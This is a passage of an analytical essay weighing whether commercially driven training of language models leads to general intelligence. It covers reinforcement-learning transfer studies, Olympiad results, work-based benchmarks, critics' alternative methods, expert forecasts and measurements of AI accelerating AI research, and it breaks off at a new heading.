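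Whether reinforcement learning adds ability may depend on how hard the practice problems are. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on invented arithmetic stories that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. Reinforcement learning on problems in this range made the models more reliable but did not let them solve more problems when given 128 attempts at each. Practice on slightly harder problems, of 11 to 14 operations, let them solve more, with gains of up to 42 per cent, but they learned little from much harder problems.

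The same experiment also tested whether reinforcement learning carried over when the arithmetic moved from one kind of story to another, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. It did when the new setting made up one per cent of the pretraining data, but not when it made up a tenth of a per cent or less.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved but reports growing agreement that the answer depends on how close a task is to what the model can already do. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) adds some evidence from inside models, identifying 13 features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in reinforcement learning and active by the end. Most experiments on either side used relatively short training on models far smaller than the leading commercial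 ones, so they probably understate what a large company can add through training.

A model's breadth comes mostly from pretraining, which covers nearly every subject people write about, whether or not anyone pays for it. Later training on tasks that customers pay for mostly makes those abilities more dependable, and extends them where the model is already close to success. Profit therefore affects which abilities become reliable first more than which abilities a model has at all. The sceptic is still right that training chosen for profit cannot be relied on to supply an ability that pretraining left out.

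### Two years at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, allows a comparison between a specialised system and general ones. In July 2024 DeepMind entered AlphaProof, which used AlphaZero's learning program with proof steps in place of game moves. It wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and a correct proof counted as a win. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

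A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35, enough for gold. Both were language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the students' time limit, without translation or a second program for geometry.

The comparison between AlphaProof and Gemini is imperfect because AlphaProof also began with a pretrained language model, Google gave Gemini a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems, and the problems differed between the two years. Even so, general training did not meaningfully hurt the 2025 models' performance at the Olympiad, which counts against Alexander Kruel's expectation that a general mind must trade efficiency at each task for flexibility.

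Companies no longer need a separate product for mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. The same model fills in tax forms and formats legal documents.

### What companies measure

How much transfer matters depends partly on whether companies want general ability, and their own definitions of AGI suggest that they want something slightly different. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". The company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing for the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). The Information reported in 2024 that a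 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI in more openly commercial terms than the charter, as systems able to earn $100 billion in profit.

A definition based on paid work is only slightly narrower than one based on everything people can do, because somebody earns a living from almost every mental ability, including comforting the bereaved, teaching toddlers and inventing new mathematics. The word "most" in the charter's definition leaves a more important gap, because a system could meet the definition and still fail at whatever people pay little for.

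Researchers have built tests from paid work. OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. It has 1,320 tasks, according to Epoch AI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied them from their own work. An expert compares a model's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The best model won or tied just under half of its comparisons when the test appeared, and about 74 per cent in a later update. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026), so the launch did not show whether the model meets the company's own definition of general intelligence.

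The Remote Labor Index is much harder for models. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether a client would accept a model's work as at least equal to the professional's. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total. A typical project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI, which helped create the test.

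| Model | Projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The newer figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By July 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) had reported a best score of 16.1 per cent. The scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and stronger models would probably do better.

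The two tests give such different results because they sample different work. Office documents are mostly text, while the freelance projects include 3D models, animation, architecture and music, so the models did much worse on the projects than their spreadsheets would suggest. When asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was a malformed shape without textures. The Center for AI Safety also found that models were no worse at projects that took people longer, and they failed at some quick ones, such as transcribing music, which doesn't take a trained musician long.

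A model could score high on these tests and still be unable to do an employee's job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks come with clear instructions and everything needed to do them. Employees often have to find out what the task is and whom to ask about it.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a newer test whose fields were chosen for their commercial value. Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields that gain most from the best models. Their test therefore covers chip design, finance, law, cybersecurity and similar work, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores only 12 per cent, so developers have much room to improve. If they adopt the test as a target, progress in the omitted industries will depend on abilities carrying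 over from the tested fields.

### What the money leaves out

Money also influences which methods researchers can try. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Their central training method was well known by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors ran large networks slowly. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in videos, and a year later another team did similar work with a handful of graphics chips.

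Hooker worries that successful methods then shape the next machines. Chip makers now design for the large matrix multiplications that transformers need, so an idea that needs another kind of calculation starts at a disadvantage, whatever its merits. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a promising approach to image recognition that ran badly on existing chips. Sceptics can therefore argue that profitable methods can crowd out better ones before anybody has tested them fairly. This does not show that a better method exists, and the history of neural networks suggests that a good one can survive a long run of bad luck.

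In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, François Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He said that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their best work and that language models had drawn attention and funding away from other research.

Nobody can check the figure of five to ten years, because nobody knows how the other approaches would have fared. The claim about attention is plausible, since a young researcher in 2024 could earn far more by improving language models than by exploring an alternative. But the boom has also increased total funding. Chollet co-founded Ndea in 2025 to pursue a different approach. Safe Superintelligence, started by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised about $3 billion by 2025 while planning to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. Investors in such companies still hope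 for profit, but they don't choose methods based on current sales.

### Generality as a product

If customers pay for particular tasks, companies might sell a separate program for each. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, made roughly this forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). As Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* explains, Drexler imagined that future AI would be much like the AI of the time, but better. One service would translate, another would design rockets, and another would run election campaigns. Each would far outperform people at its own job and be useless at the others.

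Drexler reasoned by analogy with ordinary machines. The human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers built separate machines for these tasks, the car, the crane and the gun, and each is better than a body at its own task. Engineers could likewise separate translation, invention and planning, which evolution had to fit into one brain. In 2019 Google Translate and AlphaGo were indeed unrelated programs, and nobody had a reason to combine them.

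The market has mostly moved toward general models instead, and customers now use the same one to translate, write software and plan a campaign. Scott Alexander's review had identified one reason this might happen. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and people manage them with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler accepted that some services would need such broad knowledge, so his picture allowed for general models. His main concern was whether AI would pursue its own goals or only carry out the task it received, and the spread of general models does not settle that.

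Drexler's analogy with machines fails because mental tasks have more in common than physical ones do. A car has no use for a crane's cable, but a program that translates contracts and one that drafts them both need to understand contracts. Developers who build the two programs separately have to duplicate the work of giving them that knowledge.

The saving can be large. Let G be the cost of training one general model, s the cost of building a specialised program for one task, and c the cost of adapting the general model to that task. For n tasks, the general model is cheaper when

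G + nc < ns, or n > G / (s − c)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the general model costs $1 billion to train, a specialised program for one task costs $2 million, and adapting the general model to a task costs $50,000. The general model is then cheaper if there are at least about 513 tasks, which is fewer than half the number in GDPval. If adapting the model takes only a prompt, customers can do it themselves, and the seller does not need to know what the task is.

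The same saving applies to connecting with other software. Engineers usually have to link a narrow program to each application it uses. GPT-6 Astra clicks and types in browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, so this one ability replaces many separate links. Franzen thinks this matters more to businesses for now than the argument over AGI.

Profit can favour general methods. A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot predict what they will ask for, and a model that can do only the tasks it was trained on will disappoint them. The market then selects for abilities that carry over to new tasks, which is close to what the sceptic says it fails to do. This reply is much stronger now than it was in 2011, when IBM had to rebuild parts of Watson for each new customer.

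Specialised programs, such as AlphaFold and the software that drives Waymo's cars, still do better than general ones where one task is valuable enough to justify building them, or where speed and reliability matter more than versatility. Laboratories also have reasons to favour some tasks, especially programming, which customers pay for and which helps with their own research.

The best place to look for transfer is therefore in abilities that companies have least reason to train. The Remote Labor Index includes tasks such as transcribing music and redesigning engagement rings, on which no laboratory is likely to build its business. The rise in scores from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent across the index's 23 fields is some evidence that training for more profitable work also improves performance on such tasks. But part of the rise came from a better set-up, in which the models could operate professional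 design software and a second copy of the model criticised each piece of work before it went to the judges.

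## Do the weaknesses of current models call for a different kind of method?

Critics of current AI rarely call it narrow any more. In 2026, they argue that general-purpose models have particular weaknesses that come from the way companies build them, and that more data and computing power will not remove these weaknesses. If the critics are right, companies will have to change their methods to reach general intelligence, even if their current models sell well.

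Many researchers had similar doubts. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field that included a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics and just over half in North America. Of these, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the field. Scaling up also means building larger versions of the same thing, so somebody who expected today's models to need just one new component could have answered "unlikely" too.

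The critics disagree about what to build instead, partly because they start from different weaknesses.

### Learning that lasts

The connections in a language model's network stop changing when a company releases it. The model can use whatever is in its prompt, and software can save notes for it to reread, but neither changes those connections. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, considers this the central fault. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he finds it strange that anyone expects expertise from a system that "doesn't learn at all anymore".

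Sutton and his former student Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains other minds. Every agent therefore works with a rough approximation and has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. Longer training before release cannot replace this adjustment, because nobody knows in advance what each copy of a model will encounter. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Engineers could train it on simulated data, but only after working out themselves what the data should contain.

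This is a convincing reason for a general intelligence to keep adapting, but a weaker reason to think that the network itself must change, since a new employee can also adapt by keeping good notes. Javed replies that people who lose the sense of where their limbs are cannot walk at first, but relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. They could not learn this from notes, though much office work may be closer to what can be written down.

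The obstacle to letting a network go on learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Suppose a tiny network predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. It has learned that the input (1, 0) should give 1. It is then trained on a new example, in which (1, 1) should give 3 but the network predicts 1. Gradient descent with a single step size raises both weights equally until they reach 2 and 1, which makes the new answer right but changes the old one from 1 to 2. If w₁ had a step size close to zero, because experience had shown it to be reliable, only w₂ would move, reaching 2, and both answers would be right.

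Sutton wants networks to learn a separate step size for every connection. He also wants to keep adding units with random connections, because networks that train for a long time gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, measured this loss by training a network to tell apart one pair of image categories after another. The network got 89 per cent of the images right on an early pair but 77 per cent on the two-thousandth. Regularly replacing a few little-used units, a method called continual backpropagation, prevented the decline. The networks tested were small, and Javed says a language model would need this kind of training from the beginning.

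Continual learning is one part of a larger design called OaK ("options and knowledge"). Amii's *The OaK Architecture* outlines a five-step cycle, which a baby with a rattle can illustrate.

1. The agent constructs a feature, something it can notice, such as the rattling sound.
2. It sets itself a subtask, which is to make the sound happen again.
3. It learns an option, a skill that achieves this, such as shaking the toy.
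4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts that shaking will produce the sound.
5. It plans with that model, for example by shaking the rattle to bring a parent into the room.

The results can serve as features for further cycles, so the agent's ideas should become more abstract over time without anyone designing them. Nobody has shown that this works on a large scale. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (The Tech, 2026) reports that Sutton told an MIT audience he had no large examples because reliable continual learning does not exist yet. In July he left another start-up to found Oak Lab with Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking".

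Companies have tried partial remedies. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, repeatedly retrains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using records of which suggestions people accept. In September 2025 it reported that a new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them 28 per cent more often. Javed counts this as continual learning, but considers it inefficient. The model learns what thousands of users have in common, but one user cannot teach it anything specific.

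Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tried something closer to individual study in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. A small model read a passage, wrote its own study material and trained on it. Its score on questions answered without the passage rose from 33 to 47 per cent, but it forgot earlier passages as it learned later ones.

In 2026 two commenters on Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether the barrier is technical. One suspected that companies could solve the problem but find it cheaper for now to keep scaling. The other cited an article's argument that reinforcement learning cannot turn a model trained by imitation into a continual learner.

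Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AI, would also give up imitation. Pretraining directly trains a model to write text like the text it reads. People don't learn that way, and Byrnes points out that they invented language, science and industry without any examples to copy. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple general learning method, which older parts of the brain steer with rewards. He expects a machine using this method to need far less computing power than a language model. But he says nobody has yet discovered how the method works, which makes his proposal the hardest to test.

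Models' trouble retaining what they learn is the critics' best example of a weakness that comes from the method. In 2025, GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and developers have since mostly worked around the problem with better notes rather than solved it.

### Acting in the physical world

Yann LeCun, who developed the convolutional network and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, bases his case on physical skill. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports a speech he gave in Seoul in October. He said that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, yet any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. He accepts that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, but says this is because the sequences in those fields are so predictable.

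Uncertainty is easier to handle in text than in video. A language model can give a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 possible next words, but no program can list every possible next frame of a film. A network that must predict a single frame tends to blur it. For example, if a dot is equally likely to turn black (0) or white (1), the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, a grey that never appears. Video generators avoid the blur by inventing plausible details, but in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun dismisses this as a way of understanding the real world.

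His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the future instead of the future itself. Training reduces this error:

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Here x is what a camera shows now, y is what it shows later, and a is the action taken in between. The encoder E turns each view into a shorter list of numbers, and the predictor P estimates the later list from the earlier one. E can leave out details that P can't predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, and keep the position of an approaching car. But E could also give every view the same list, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless, so developers have to add safeguards against that.

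A machine with such a predictor, which LeCun calls a world model, can plan by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the one that ends closest to its goal. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports LeCun's complaint that almost none of today's AI agents can predict what their actions will do. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) puts the first funding for AMI, LeCun's company for building world models, at about $1 billion.

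There is early evidence that the approach works. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025 while LeCun was still at the company, was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could then control robot arms to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories absent from its training data, succeeding 65 to 80 per cent of the time. That is impressive for so little robot data, but picking up and placing objects is much simpler than clearing a kitchen.

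LeCun's favourite statistic is less persuasive. He estimates that a four-year-old's eyes have sent about 10¹⁴ bytes to the brain, roughly as much data as all the public text on the internet. But children blind from birth also learn that cups fall and water spills, so the volume of visual data cannot be what matters most.

Robots remain far behind language models. In December 2025 the winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which sets a simulated robot 50 long household tasks, scored 26 per cent, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Robotics has advanced quickly since then, and Claude Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was not explicitly trained for, but Waymo's trouble with construction zones suggests that the gap has not closed.

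Developers have approached the problem with much the same method that produced language models. The company Physical Intelligence starts with a network pretrained on images, text and robot recordings, then has robots practise while people correct their mistakes. In November 2025 it reported that practice had more than doubled the rate at which its robots completed some of the hardest jobs, including making espresso and folding laundry, and had roughly halved their failures.

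Poor physical skill is good evidence against training on text alone but weak evidence against large neural networks. The web contains little information about how hard to grip a wet glass, so a shortage of data could explain much of the gap. LeCun's system is itself a large neural network, trained by gradient descent on an enormous amount of data. If it succeeds, it will confirm his view of language models but refute sceptics who reject all large neural networks.

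Sutton does not think LeCun's side of the field has the right idea of a world model either. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) reports his criticism of world models that amount to low-level simulators of physics. Sutton thinks a world model should be able to answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" LeCun's design allows abstract predictions, so their views may be closer than this criticism suggests, but neither has a system that can answer such a question.

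### Unfamiliar problems and explicit rules

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks generalise unreliably and need help from symbolic AI (programs that apply explicit rules). One of his examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In 2025 researchers at Apple found that language models could solve it with a few discs but failed completely with more. Marcus still cites the result in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*.

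The failure could come from misunderstanding the puzzle or from small errors adding up. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs. A model that understands the puzzle perfectly but gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete all 1,023 on only about 36 per cent of attempts. But a person who understands the puzzle can also write a short program that solves it for any number of discs: move all but the largest disc out of the way, move the largest, then put the others back on top. Current models can write and run that program too. Marcus replies that the program is symbolic AI, so the success partly supports his position.

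Marcus makes the same argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes part of the software around the model as a conditional statement with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He concludes that the product improved because it combines neural networks with symbols, not because of scaling. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, also from 2026, he says that language models will not reach AGI without symbolic techniques.

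The surrounding software matters, as OpenAI found when two settings tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3. But the presence of rules in a successful product does not show how much they contributed. Measuring that would require running an old model in the new software and a new model in the old software, then comparing the results. Marcus's description of the code doesn't provide that comparison. An expert system, whose rules people wrote one by one, is also very different from a network that writes a new program whenever it needs one.

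Sublime goes further than Marcus, arguing in a 2024 paper that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI because they cannot handle hard rules, have fixed inputs and outputs, need a differentiable measure of success, and gain less and less from further training. He does not propose a specific replacement. The paper appeared again at AAAI's conference in 2025. Later developments have weakened several of these points.

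A differentiable measure is one whose slope a computer can calculate, as gradient descent requires. Sublime doubts that anyone can define one for tasks where the best answer is unknown. Reinforcement learning gets round this with the following identity:

slope of average reward = average of [R × slope of log π(answer)]

Here π is the probability that the model gives to an answer and R is the reward for that answer. Training requires the slope of π, which a neural network always has, but not the slope of R, which can be any number from any source. For example, R can be 1 when a proof checker accepts an answer and 0 when it does not. The checker applies strict logical rules, so such rules can shape a network's training.

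A fixed input is also less restrictive than it sounds. A language model takes in only pieces of text, but text can describe a chess position, a tax return or commands for a robot. By 2026 one model could handle much of games, pictures and conversation. Sublime had treated the separate types of AI for these three tasks as proof that none was general.

His argument about diminishing returns is more interesting. He reasons that as training examples increase, a network of fixed design generalises less and less beyond them, so improvement must eventually stop. Shrinking gains do not imply this. If each gain is half the last (10, 5, 2.5 and so on), the total never exceeds 20. But if the nth gain is 10/n (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the gains also shrink towards zero, yet their total grows without limit. Even if there is a ceiling, it need not lie below human ability.

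Measurements of reliability support the critics more strongly. In November 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours 49 minutes, but could complete 80 per cent only of those that take 27 minutes. If the model made random errors at a constant rate, the second figure would be log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 32 per cent, of the first, which is 93 minutes. The much lower estimate of 27 minutes suggests that the model found some short tasks unexpectedly hard, which is consistent with uneven ability. Newer models can complete far longer tasks, so these figures are better evidence of the pattern than of current ability.

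### Mathematics and physics in 2026

In late February 2026, Donald Knuth, one of the most respected figures in computer science, learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had spent several weeks on. He responded that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days" (Willison, 2026). Just over six months later, AI solved a much more famous problem.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For close to a century, nobody knew whether they could "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow reaches infinite speed in a finite time. For example, a quantity y that starts at 1 and grows at the rate y² equals 1/(1 − t) at time t, so it becomes infinite at t = 1. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million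 Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) announced the result the same day. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is equivalent to one agent working for about a hundred years.

Sutton had claimed in July that current systems repackage human knowledge and cannot discover anything on their own, as *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026) reports. The Navier–Stokes proof contradicts this. Computers have checked the proof, and no person had published one before, so it cannot be described as repackaging.

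It is harder to say how much of the idea was new. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about it. OpenAI denies having seen their work. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an open letter from a Belgian researcher, points out that Buckmaster credits the basic approach to two others, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who spent years studying how outside forces can make fluids blow up. On this account, AI extended a human research programme, which is also what most mathematicians do most of the time, so it hardly counts as a failure.

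In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Brumfiel (2026) reports that several mathematicians were also disappointed because the solution was not teaching them much. Great proofs often matter because they introduce concepts that other people can use. Javed thinks current systems completely lack the ability to form new abstractions and plan with them. The Navier–Stokes proof is consistent with his view, but a single proof that people find unilluminating is weak evidence for it.

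*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 physics research calculations whose answers nobody had published. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several answers looked wrong at first, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions. With only 50 problems, the true success rate could be from about 89 per cent to nearly 100, but even the lower figure would be remarkable.

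These results rule out the view that current methods can only repeat their training data or must fail on hard problems they have not seen. They also weaken Marcus's general complaint about reliability, at least for clearly stated problems.

They leave the other weaknesses almost untouched. Sutton and Javed had already answered this kind of evidence before September by arguing that the rules of mathematics and board games are known in advance. A proof checker determines exactly what follows from each step, so a system never has to learn how its world works. Developers can also check answers in both fields, so they can reward correct ones in training on a huge scale. The physics test is somewhat stronger evidence, since the model had no answer key while it worked. But people chose the questions and stated them precisely, and nobody does that for a manager whose staff are unhappy or a doctor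 whose patient is leaving something out.

Sutton overstates his case when he adds that no system has ever learned a model of its world and then planned with it. DeepMind's MuZero did so in 2019, mastering Go, chess and dozens of video games without being given their rules. In 2026 language models did it for the ARC-AGI-3 games by writing the rules as programs. Javed makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that no system plans with abstractions it discovered itself. Even so, a program that a model writes to describe an unfamiliar game is close to a counterexample.

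### Forecasts

DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg expect AGI soon. The Free Press Journal reported Hassabis's latest estimate in October 2026, and Digg reported Legg's in November. LeCun gave his estimate at Brown in April, and *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* (金, 2026) reports Sutton's.

| Forecaster | Estimate | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | 65% before 2028 | "Minimal AGI": an agent can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can |
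| Hassabis | Two to three years | A system has the full range of human cognitive abilities |
| LeCun | Five years at the very best | Researchers are convinced that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence |
| Sutton | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 | People understand intelligence in depth |

The forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, because each is about a different event. Engineers might build Legg's minimal AGI without understanding intelligence in Sutton's sense, just as people made steel long before they understood its chemistry. LeCun does disagree with the other two men, since he doubts that anyone will even be sure of the right approach by the time those two expect success. All four have a professional or financial interest in their own approach.

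Hassabis has proposed a demanding test of his definition, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This would test the ability to form new concepts, which the Navier–Stokes proof did not clearly show. A pass would be close to decisive evidence of that ability, but a failure would be harder to interpret because far less text existed by 1911 than current models need for training.

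Someone can also expect AGI soon without believing that current methods are enough. In late 2025 Hassabis said that scaling would be at least a key part of AGI, but that one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. With that view, he could have answered "unlikely" on the AAAI survey and still expected AGI by 2029.

### When is a changed method a new one?

The dispute over whether AI needs a new method depends partly on what counts as one, as reinforcement learning shows. Before 2024, critics could fairly say that language models mostly imitated text and had no goals of their own in training. Companies then added reinforcement learning on a large scale, and the models became much better at mathematics and programming. Defenders of current methods see the same networks with an extra stage of training, while critics see companies adopting an idea that pure scaling had left out. 金 (2026),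 in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, reports that Sutton welcomes AI agents as a return to learning from experience, which the industry had neglected for years.

The reasoning models of 2026 descend from both GPT-1 and game-playing systems such as AlphaZero. Sutton cites AlphaProof as evidence for learning from experience, but it began with a pretrained language model. In *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that language models could be a foundation for later learning, and AlphaProof supports his view at least as well as it supports Sutton's.

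It is more useful to ask how much of the present technology each proposal would keep than whether it counts as a new method. If defenders can include every addition in "current methods" and critics can call every addition a new method, no result could count against either side.

| Proposal | What it keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Language models | Adds programs with explicit rules |
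| LeCun | Large neural networks and gradient descent | Predicts summaries of video instead of words |
| Sutton | Neural networks, gradient descent and rewards | Learning never stops, and the agent sets its own subtasks |
| Byrnes | Unclear | Uses the brain's learning method, once someone discovers it |

None of the first three proposals is like the step from a spear to a missile. Marcus would keep almost everything. LeCun and Sutton would have to train new networks from scratch, but they would reuse the chips, the software and much of the mathematics. Only Byrnes describes a method that might draw very little on current ones, and even he expects it to learn by reward and prediction, which AI researchers have studied for decades.

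The two sides could make their disagreement testable by agreeing beforehand on what would count as evidence for each. If a model whose connections never change did an ordinary office job for a year, relying only on its notes, and its employer was as satisfied as with a good human recruit, Sutton would be wrong about what that kind of work requires. If companies succeeded only after letting each copy of a model keep changing as it worked, he would be right that they needed to change the method. The companies could still reply, correctly, that the result was a large neural network trained by gradient descent.

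## If new methods are needed, could current AI find them, and would today's safety work still apply?

Sutton, LeCun and Byrnes are all looking for something that they think current methods lack, and an AI system might find it before they do. A model could invent a way of learning quite unlike its own without being generally intelligent. It would only need to be good at AI research, which consists largely of programming, mathematics and experiments on computers, the areas where current models are strongest. If this works, current AI could pass the test of supply by providing tools or knowledge for a later technology, even if it fails the tests of mechanism and ceiling.

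### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies regularly publish figures on how far AI is building its own successors. It reports that Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then graded the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.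 "Led" is the level just below full autonomy, where AI does most of a task from general instructions and people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

The figure could be too high because Claude both gathered and graded the evidence, but a constant bias would not explain the steep rise since February. The larger limitation is that the figure covers all kinds of development work, most of which has nothing to do with inventing a new method.

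*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week outside investigation of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so others cannot check the reasoning.

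If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model from economics:

rate of software progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

A model's improvement comes partly from better software and partly from bigger training runs. Doubling the overall rate of improvement without extra computing power therefore requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If software progress grows with the square root of labour, that takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times. The closeness of the two figures is limited evidence that either is right, because Cotra's depends heavily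 on the assumed formula and the staff were estimating their own productivity.

A company could become ten times as productive and still only refine its existing methods. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research. There is less evidence about AI's research judgement than about its engineering. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions, for comparison with the human researcher's choice. Its score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. This tests a real research skill, but someone else had already chosen the topic of each session.

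### Algorithms that AI has found

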